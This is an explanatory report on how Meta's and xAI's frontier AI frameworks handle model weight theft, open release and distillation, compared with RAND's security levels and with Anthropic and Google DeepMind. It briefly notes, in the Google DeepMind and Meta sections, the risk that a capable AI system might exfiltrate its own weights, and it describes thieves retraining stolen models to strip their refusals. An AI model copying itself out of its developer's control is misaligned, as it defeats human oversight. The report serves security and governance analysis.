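# Model weight security in Meta's and xAI's frontier AI frameworks, and the criticism of them

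## What does it take to protect model weights, and what have Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, develop frontier AI models, those at or near the limit of what AI can do. In February 2025 each published the first version of its frontier framework, a company policy on severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Any such policy also deals with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Weight security refers to the measures that stop unauthorised people from copying the weights or tampering with them. Critics usually judge Meta's and xAI's promises on weight security against those of two competitors, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind,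 which makes Gemini.

### What a thief gains

Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to protect weights, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model was cheap by comparison, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who stole the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, to run it, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

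Exfiltration, the copying of weights out of the developer's systems without permission, also lets the thief bypass safeguards. When a customer uses Claude or Grok, each request goes to the developer's servers, where filters screen it and staff can investigate and close suspicious accounts. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, outside these controls. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the thief can retrain it until it stops refusing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this loss of safeguards as its reason for guarding weights, and it includes the risk that a capable AI system might exfiltrate itself.

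Open release, which means publishing weights for anyone to download, removes the same safeguards for every user at once, and the developer cannot undo it. Unlike with theft, the developer can test the model first and withhold it if the results are bad. RAND wanted this decision to depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access, and noted that securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public. It also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

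### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranked attackers by the resources they can put into an operation. The lowest category is one person with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is a state operation with a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to that ranking.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
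| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted malware | Multi-factor login, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Managed access rights, regular penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them, no access by one person acting alone |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking services | Isolation of the weights, hardened data centres |
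| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks cut off from the outside world, hardware that releases a model's answers but never its weights |

Each RAND security level describes an aim. RAND also listed concrete measures for each level, but warned that the lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Google DeepMind adopts only the aims. Two developers can therefore claim the same level while using quite different controls.

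Weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a copy in transit is easier to notice than a stolen document, and most employees need to use the weights but not read them. Even so, RAND did not think any developer could reach SL5, the top security level, in 2024. It expected that to take years of development and probably help from national security agencies. It wanted investment to begin at once and to go well beyond what companies seemed likely to spend.

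Anthropic's experience since then suggests that the caution was justified. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of retired safety targets, describes a project begun in 2026 to simulate the company's work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on general hardening. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, two years after RAND's study, the project was still at the prototype stage. Anthropic had working prototypes, had listed the controls it would need and had started to install some of them, but it had put little effort into physical protection. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

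### Why companies publish frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had one. The first international push for such policies came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which explains when Meta and xAI published their first versions. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats.

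California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Because it is a statute, it did not require Meta or xAI to sign anything.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter goes furthest of the three. Signatories must set a Security Goal stating which attackers their security is designed to withstand, and these must include insiders and outside attackers below state level. METR (2025) quotes the chapter's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework, a term the Code defines as going beyond best practice. xAI signed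 only this chapter. Meta signed none of the Code, though the AI Act still requires it to secure its most capable models adequately. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption may do little for a developer near the frontier, but it covers more models each time someone releases the weights of a stronger model.

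None of the three texts prescribes a RAND level. The Code sets a minimum standard, and the other two let the developer choose its own. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expected this kind of self-regulation to produce uneven security. They thought government-enforced standards offered the best prospect of defending against states but would burden industry the most. For now, a company's framework can be judged against those of its peers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's scale in their frameworks, while Meta's and xAI's name no RAND level.

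### Anthropic: a firm bar, then a conditional one

In 2025 Anthropic promised to apply its ASL-3 Security Standard to models that could either significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or automate entry-level AI research. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a package of safeguards. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic as a target.

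In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the old policy as a promise to pause if the measures were not ready in time. Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 standard into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this step as a precaution. The planned controls included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, making that access expire, and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

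That same month Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (employees working for a foreign government). Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders as well as all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger arises when large numbers of people get hold of an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) is more likely than theft to cause that. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights. But a single insider who posts the weights online gives an unguarded model to everyone who downloads it, so having few possible thieves does not limit the number of eventual users.

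The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) presented as keeping what had worked and adding transparency. The company now argues that the world may become less safe if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

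For models that help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it advises the industry only to take precautions against "opportunistic theft". For models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new weapons of this type, it advises roughly SL4 security but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. The gap between its advice and its promises is widest for models that could automate AI research. It advises the industry to reach about SL4 for these models too, and to withstand even malicious employees with the fullest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own standard stopped covering these insiders in 2025. For these models, Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical development work.

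Anthropic's policy still contains some binding commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with comparable models have strong protections, it will match them or wait. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic may never have, as the policy more or less acknowledges.

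The rewrite also added obligations that were not in the 2025 policy. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks and its safeguards, including security, and it keeps a public list of dated goals. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a set of security improvements on that list by 1 July 2027, and in October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres. The same document considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, about six months before that target date. Anthropic also states there that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

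Anthropic has gone beyond its written commitments. At the end of November 2026, it announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The policy allows such pauses at any time, but outsiders can hardly count on another one.

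### Google DeepMind: a higher bar that was never binding

Google DeepMind's framework dates from May 2024. The second version, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that February, recommended a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. It recommended SL2 where the risk was misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the September 2025 version reserved the highest recommendation, SL4, for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

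Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, tightened security against misuse by introducing "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Possible measures include dedicated insider-risk staff, identity checks, and round-the-clock incident response. The level applies to three capabilities: uplift (what a model adds to what a person could already do) towards severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, similar uplift for cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, still reported that level in September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the model against the critical levels and the lower "tracked" levels that version 3.1 introduced.

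Google DeepMind's security standard for misuse risks still does not cover state attackers. The company grants that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences could adapt after a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It calls for more protection only as a model's ability to do AI research grows, with SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress and SL4 for one that can replace whole research teams. On paper, Google DeepMind's current text is more demanding about insiders than Anthropic's, and it ties SL4 to a capability much as Anthropic's advice to the industry does.

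All of these levels are recommendations, as they were in 2025. A model can pass with weaker security if Google DeepMind otherwise considers it adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. That clause allows the weakest competitor's security to lower the standard. The framework adds that the whole field must adopt SL4. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed the higher misuse bar but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. Even for a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind may set the recommended security aside if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

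## What does Meta promise on guarding weights and on publishing them?

Meta bases its security for a model's weights on how dangerous it judges the model to be. Until 2026 it published the weights of its main language models, the Llama series, so its framework has to cover both theft and deliberate publication.

### The framework of February 2025

The first version of Meta's framework, the Frontier AI Framework, is dated 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025). It starts from catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to each outcome. In one scenario, small groups with little expertise learn enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Meta tests how much a model would help with such scenarios, then assigns the model to a moderate, high or critical risk threshold.

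A model counted as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Under a literal reading, a model would not count as critical if a competitor's model could do the same job. A model counted as high if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it, and as moderate if it gave no significant uplift. Meta set no numbers for uplift because it considered the science of evaluation too weak to support them. Senior managers made the final assessment.

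For high-risk models, Meta promised to limit access to a core research team and to add "security protections to prevent hacking or exfiltration". For critical models, it promised to limit access to a small number of experts, but to add the protections only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The promise to prevent theft was therefore weaker for the most dangerous models than for high-risk ones. The technical exception is easy to defend, given RAND's doubts about stopping the most capable states, but the commercial one is harder to defend because it lets Meta weigh security against cost for the models whose theft would do the most harm.

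At the moderate threshold, security depended on how Meta planned to release the model. That makes sense for a model Meta intends to publish, but it set no minimum level of protection for moderate-risk models that Meta kept closed.

Meta's release rules were "Stop development" for critical models, "Do not release" for high-risk ones and "Release" for moderate ones. Meta also wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Neither prohibition was final. Meta would add safeguards to a high-risk model to bring its risk down to moderate. It would pause development of a critical model and check whether other barriers still stood between the threat scenario and a catastrophe. If it found some, it would add them to the framework and rate the model again, which could lower the rating to high. Otherwise the pause would last until Meta had identified adequate safeguards.

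In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and by early March anyone could download a copy online. This is the Meta leak that RAND counted. The 2025 framework still allowed a "limited release" to trusted outside partners, and its definition of that term set no conditions on how the partners must protect the weights.

### What changed in April 2026

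Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the first version. A day later, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described it as "more rigorous". The new framework adds loss of human control over AI as a third risk area and has a change log at the back. The two versions compare as follows:

| Threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
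| Critical | "Stop development". Access only for a small number of experts. Protection against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | "Develop with Mitigations". Heightened access controls overseen by senior executives, subject to the same limit |
| High | "Do not release". Access only for a core research team. Protection against theft | "Deploy with mitigations". Heightened access controls. Protection against theft and tampering |
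| Moderate | "Release". Security depends on the release strategy | "Deploy". Security depends on the deployment strategy |

The conditions behind Meta's risk labels changed much less than the labels themselves, which look like a retreat because no rating now carries an instruction to stop. Under the old rules, Meta could already release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced its risk to moderate. Under the new ones, Meta must have defined, implemented and validated those safeguards first, which is somewhat stricter on paper. The same condition applies to further development of a critical model, where in 2025 Meta only had to have "identified" adequate safeguards. (The table in the new framework is looser and requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels".) Meta also dropped the procedure by which it could add barriers to the framework and then lower a model's rating.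 The main thing Meta gave up was its 2025 promise to pause by default and then look for a way to continue. It now plans to continue if it can meet the conditions.

In its change log, Meta presents "substantially contribute" as the new main test for both high and critical models, replacing "uniquely enable". A model contributes substantially if it is a material factor in a scenario. The critical threshold is now wider because it covers models whose continued development alone could contribute substantially to a scenario. A model that becomes dangerous only when deployed must still uniquely enable a scenario, and pose a risk Meta cannot mitigate, to count as critical. The old test for high models was significant uplift, so that threshold changed less than a reader of the log would think.

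The log omits two changes that matter for weights. The first is the clearest loosening of Meta's security promises. Meta has dropped its references to a "small number of experts" and the "core research team", and now promises "heightened access controls" without saying how many people may keep access.

The other change tightens the framework. In both versions, an outcome is in scope only if nobody could already cause it with existing tools. Since April 2026, general-purpose AI has not counted as one of those tools, so Meta can no longer rule out an outcome because a competitor's model already makes it possible. This could matter a lot for open releases, where a developer might otherwise point to comparable weights already online. But the tightening is incomplete, because Meta still defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who have existing AI models.

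### An undefined baseline and a demanding test

Meta now says that, for the frontier models it releases, it maintains processes to ensure that weight security "meets a baseline of controls" against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. This nominally fills the gap at the moderate threshold, but Meta does not list the controls or say how skilled or well funded an attacker they should withstand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind at least describe the attackers they plan to defend against. People outside Meta cannot check whether it has met its baseline.

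The framework is also unclear about how the risk of theft should affect a model's rating. For chemical and biological risks, Meta defines the critical rating partly by whether a model could contribute to a scenario before full deployment, including through "weight exfiltration". A thief can remove the safeguards, so on a literal reading any model that is dangerous without them could be critical. Meta has not applied the definition that way. Meta lists a model exfiltrating itself among emerging risks, which it does not yet rate.

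The promises on open release are more specific. For a closed model, Meta tests its safeguards against people who can only send requests and try to trick the model into answering. For an open release, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour by training it further. If Meta is thinking of publishing the weights, it promises to train the model in the dangerous field, much as a malicious downloader would, and measure how capable it could become.

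If applied strictly, this rule gives refusal training little weight. An open model would have to either lack the dangerous capability or have safeguards that survive retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists making safeguards harder to remove, and testing them against tampering, among the field's unsolved problems.

The framework's one numerical example for biological risk fits closed models better than open ones, because its figures describe the model as Meta ships it and are weak evidence about a copy that someone has retrained. The example uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support biological weapons development. Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under adversarial attack, though it may require higher rates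 in riskier settings.

Meta no longer states an intention to keep releasing models openly. Instead, it refers to sharing weights "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". It also promises to publish a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, covering the model's risk tests, safeguards and release decision. Meta says it would update the report promptly when a model moves from closed deployment to open release.

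### Muse Spark as a closed model

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, on 8 April 2026. It did not release the weights, a break with its earlier open models (Fortune, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. The model's biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting were well above human expert level, and Meta could not rule out that releasing it without safeguards would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. The report rates cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower.

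Meta then added refusals, tools to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' long-term behaviour. The deployed assistant refused 98% of the BioTIER requests. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and approved the release. This conclusion depended on keeping the weights closed, because Meta assumed "a user without access to model weights" and so left malicious retraining out of the assessment. Meta also did not fully assess whether the model could help a well-resourced group develop new biological weapons, and postponed that work until a future deployment called for it.

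The report covers weight security in about half a page. Meta keeps a central inventory of where its weights are and looks for unlisted copies. It scores each checkpoint, a saved state of the model, for sensitivity and applies stronger controls to the more sensitive ones. It restricts who can read or change weights, has a central unit that monitors for theft and tampering, and studies likely attackers. These are reasonable measures, and more than the framework itself discloses. But Meta does not say how many people have access, which attackers it expects to stop or how the controls have performed in tests.

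Meta then published two further reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a June variant that reasons for longer, and gives it the same risk ratings. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, covers a model that Meta also offered to outside developers through an API, which lets their software use the model without holding the weights. The chemical and biological rating before safeguards was still high, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cyber risk. The model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on a single attempt, up from 65% for its predecessor. Meta adapted its safeguards to the API and again put the remaining risk at moderate or lower. On weight security, the report only refers back to the April report.

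### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights with a small model, Muse Glimmer. *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) reported the launch on 10 August. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) covered it alongside an essay in favour of openness by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Under the April framework, a model at that level is safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against these threats, so retraining should matter much less.

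Meta has not published the weights of all its larger models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. It has kept another model, Muse Wonder, closed. But on 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls it the strongest American-made open model "by quite some margin".

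Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model has 816 billion parameters, or weights, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta encourages developers to customise it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says that the PyTorch software library supports further training of the model. Developers need such tools for legitimate work, but malicious users can also use them to retrain the model.

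The announcement deals with safety in a few sentences. Meta acknowledges that open weights carry their own considerations and says it therefore gave the model additional safety training. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the thresholds for release. It does not give the model's rating before safeguards or say whether testers were able to train the safeguards away. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". As of early December, neither that report nor a separate risk report for Muse Spark 1.2 could be found. The announcement does not justify publishing weights whose safeguards users can train away, though the model card may contain a fuller argument.

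Both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 were rated high-risk before safeguards, and Meta reduced the risk partly by monitoring how people used them, which it cannot do when a copy runs on someone else's computer. To pass the April test, Muse Spark 1.2 would need either weaker dangerous capabilities than its predecessors, perhaps because Meta had removed certain knowledge, or safeguards that resist retraining. Meta could also argue that similar open models from China already exist, but it does not do so in the announcement.

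The April test may no longer have applied. Meta says it evaluated the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that does not appear in the April text. Meta does not explain in the announcement whether this is the same policy under a new title or a revision with different thresholds. If the April reporting rules still hold, they required Meta to publish an update promptly when it opened the weights. The first Muse Spark report is dated 20 days after that model's launch. Seven weeks after the release of Muse Spark Open, Meta had still not published the full report it promised.

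Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approves a release, and the company's board of directors provides general oversight. Meta announced a separate independent board in August, after the April framework was written, so the framework gives it no powers. The announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention that board or any outside approval of the release.

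## What does xAI promise on guarding weights and on publishing them?

xAI does not tie weight security to how dangerous a model is, as Meta does. Each of its frameworks describes one standard of protection for every model it covers. METR counts weight security among the main components of frontier frameworks, but in 2025 xAI dealt with it in a few lines under "Operational and Societal Risks", next to its plans for truth-seeking AI tools. xAI has rewritten those lines three times. None of its frameworks sets conditions for publishing weights.

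### Four versions of the security promise

xAI's draft of February 2025 addressed theft in one sentence, in which xAI wrote that it intended to put in place enough security to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing Grok. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the versions of Grok that xAI was already running or training. xAI planned to update the draft within three months.

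In the next version, the Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, published about six months later, xAI (2025) dropped the restriction to future models and stated that it "has implemented" security sufficient to stop the same attacker. This is the strongest claim in the four texts because it asserts that the protection exists and works, but the framework names no controls against theft. xAI also replaced "Grok" with "critical model information", which could include a model's architecture and code as well as its weights.

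xAI supplied some on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. In the renamed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2025) repeated the August claim and listed encryption of model weights, role-based access controls and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, but servers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it does little against someone who controls those servers. Role-based access gives employees only the permissions their jobs require. RAND's controls against insiders go further, since they prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone. xAI may have such a rule, but it does not promise one.

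xAI does not use RAND's scale, so placing "motivated non-state actor" on it is a matter of interpretation. Read literally, the phrase covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, which RAND expects a developer to stop only at SL3. If xAI was thinking mainly of outside hackers, SL2 would be closer. "Motivated" suggests an attacker who chooses xAI as a target and persists, so SL3 fits the wording better. The controls that xAI listed in December look more like SL2.

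As of early December, xAI's latest framework appears to be the one dated 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) promises to maintain a documented Security Goal, of the kind the EU Code requires, and to review it every year, but no longer claims that its security is sufficient to stop any particular attacker. Its list of attackers includes sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors.

On paper this is more ambitious than the EU Code's minimum, which stops below state level, and than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. But xAI has not published the goal, and the list of attackers does not show how much effort from each attacker the security should withstand. RAND separates routine operations by the leading state hacking services (SL4) from their top-priority operations (SL5), and both are far harder to stop than a small group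 with some state backing. xAI has reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but it could still name the attackers it does not expect to stop, as Anthropic does.

The claim has also become harder to disprove, because xAI now says only which attackers it designs its security against. If a criminal group had stolen Grok's weights in the autumn of 2025, xAI's published statement would have been false. The same theft today would not contradict the framework.

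| Version | Stated result | Measures named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Intends to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", for future models only | None |
| August 2025 | Already has security sufficient to stop the same attacker | Protection against distillation |
| December 2025 | Same as August | Adds encryption of weights, role-based access and monitoring |
| June 2026 | None. An unpublished Security Goal covers insiders and state-sponsored actors | Adds NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3 and SOC 2 Type II |

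### What the two standards show

In June 2026 xAI wrote that its security was based on NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3 and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Both are well-established standards for protecting ordinary business and government data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote SP 800-171 for contractors, universities and other organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Revision 3, from May 2024, includes requirements for access control, logging, staff screening and physical protection. Most would help protect weights, as they would any confidential file. They do not address the particular difficulty with weights, which is that the servers answering users' requests need constant access to them.

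NIST also wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for organisations that face "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded attackers often working for a state. xAI counts state-sponsored actors among its attackers but does not mention the supplement. It says it based its standards on SP 800-171 but does not claim to meet every requirement. NIST does not certify compliance, and an organisation can assess itself.

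The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created SOC 2 so that companies handling customers' data could show, through an outside auditor's report, that their controls were sound. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. A Type II report could show, for instance, that xAI withdraws access from employees who leave.

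However, a company chooses which systems to include in its audit. xAI does not specify what its audits cover, and an audit of the service that customers use might leave out the computers that train Grok. The auditor also checks the company's controls against general criteria and does not estimate how large an operation it would take to steal the weights. A clean report is therefore decent evidence of good routine security, but weak evidence that xAI could stop a state from stealing the weights.

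xAI does not explain why it chose a standard for government contractors, but the choice may be related to its new owner. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's systems hold classified and other government-controlled information.

### Why xAI treats distillation as a security problem

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, are particularly useful for this training. Since August 2025, xAI has listed measures against large-scale extraction of these traces as part of its information security. xAI argues that distillation quickly reproduces advanced capabilities with much less computing power than the original model needed. It cites the DeepSeek-R1 paper, in which the Chinese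 company DeepSeek improved smaller models by training them on R1's outputs.

xAI has a point. Locking up the weights achieves less if a rival can rebuild much of the model by sending it enough questions. It also has an obvious commercial interest in preventing this. The defences are different from those against theft, though. They might include limits on requests, detection of coordinated accounts, and hiding the reasoning traces from users. xAI does not describe which of these it uses.

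Distillation is also less dangerous than exfiltration in at least one way. The distiller needs their own model to train and can learn only from the answers Grok gives. If Grok reliably refuses to help with a biological weapon, the distiller has no such answers to use, but someone who has the weights can train Grok to stop refusing.

### No rule for publishing weights

xAI's 2025 texts relied on benchmark thresholds to decide whether a model was safe to deploy. The February draft contained only example figures. One was a maximum score of 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 82%. In August xAI set two actual limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

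xAI set no separate threshold for open release, and the biology and chemistry limit is a poor fit for it. xAI keeps Grok from answering restricted questions partly by means of filters that monitor conversations, and a downloaded copy runs without them.

A poor benchmark result did not necessarily rule out a release. In the February draft, xAI allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks found by a benchmark. Its example was a model with a high risk of misuse for cyberattacks that might be "beneficial to release overall" because it helped defenders more. In the August and December versions, xAI instead used the example of a release to "certain trusted parties", but the general exception still covered any "type of release", which could include publishing the weights.

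The June 2026 framework drops both this exception and the numerical limits. xAI now promises to develop, market or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. The rule is stricter in form, but xAI does not publish the risk tiers it uses to decide what is acceptable. For open release, the framework offers only this general test and a promise that safeguards will take into account the model's "release and distribution strategy". It has no equivalent of Meta's promise to retrain a model in a dangerous field before publishing its weights.

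Several of the remaining measures work only while xAI runs the model itself. These include restricting some functions to trusted partners, closing accounts after an incident and temporarily shutting down a system.

### The Grok models that xAI has published

xAI released the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, almost a year before its first framework. The model has 314 billion parameters and comes with the Apache 2 licence, which permits almost any use. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that xAI disclosed very little about its training data. xAI described the model as not fine-tuned for any particular task, so it presumably had no refusal training to remove.

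The second release came within four days of the August 2025 framework. Alomar (2025) reported on 24 August, in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, that xAI had published the weights of the model Musk calls Grok 2.5. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, gives instructions for downloading about 500 gigabytes of files and running them on eight graphics processors. It links to a licence but includes no risk assessment or results of tests against the limits xAI had just adopted. The European Open Source AI Index, in its *Grok 2* entry, also found no accompanying paper or datasheet. xAI may have tested the model without publishing the results.

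The licence forbids people to use Grok 2 to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. xAI tries to block such training by technical means on its own service, but for Grok 2 it relies on the licence, which a malicious user can ignore. Retraining for other purposes is routine, and the download page lists seven fine-tuned versions of Grok 2.

Releasing Grok 2's weights probably added little danger, because the model dated from 2024 and OpenAI had recently published two open models of its own (Jiang, *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). xAI could have made that comparison in a page or two, which would have given outsiders something to check and set a precedent to follow when releasing stronger models.

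xAI was supposed to open-source Grok 3 next. In August 2025 Musk said this would happen in about six months, and in February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether it still would, as TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported. A summary of a Reddit discussion from around July, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, still described the weights as unreleased. That is a weak source, but there was no sign of a release by early December either. Musk had given a date for the release but had not made it conditional on any safety test.

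xAI did publish the code of Grok Build, a programming tool, in July 2026. This was ordinary software and did not include the weights of a Grok model.

### Security incidents and the SpaceX takeover

xAI's weights have become more attractive to thieves. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely followed index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a Grok model. The known incidents concern other things, and some of them say more about weight security than others.

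The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had exposed an access key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The security company GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. In July, Krebs reported that an employee of the US government's DOGE office had leaked another key, which gave access to about 50 xAI models.

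These keys let people send requests to the models but not copy their weights. Someone could still have used them for distillation, or to query unreleased models that might not yet have had all their safeguards. The first key kept working for two months, which is a bad sign for xAI's monitoring at the time. Those months fell between the February draft, in which xAI said only that it intended to have adequate security, and the August text, in which it said that it did.

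At the end of August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a federal court in California. It accused him of taking trade secrets related to Grok before he left for a job at OpenAI. If the allegations are true, an employee copied valuable material out of the company, and he was the kind of motivated non-state actor that xAI said it could stop. The suit is not evidence that he took weights. Nor would it prove that he could have taken a model, since documents are easier to smuggle out than weights.

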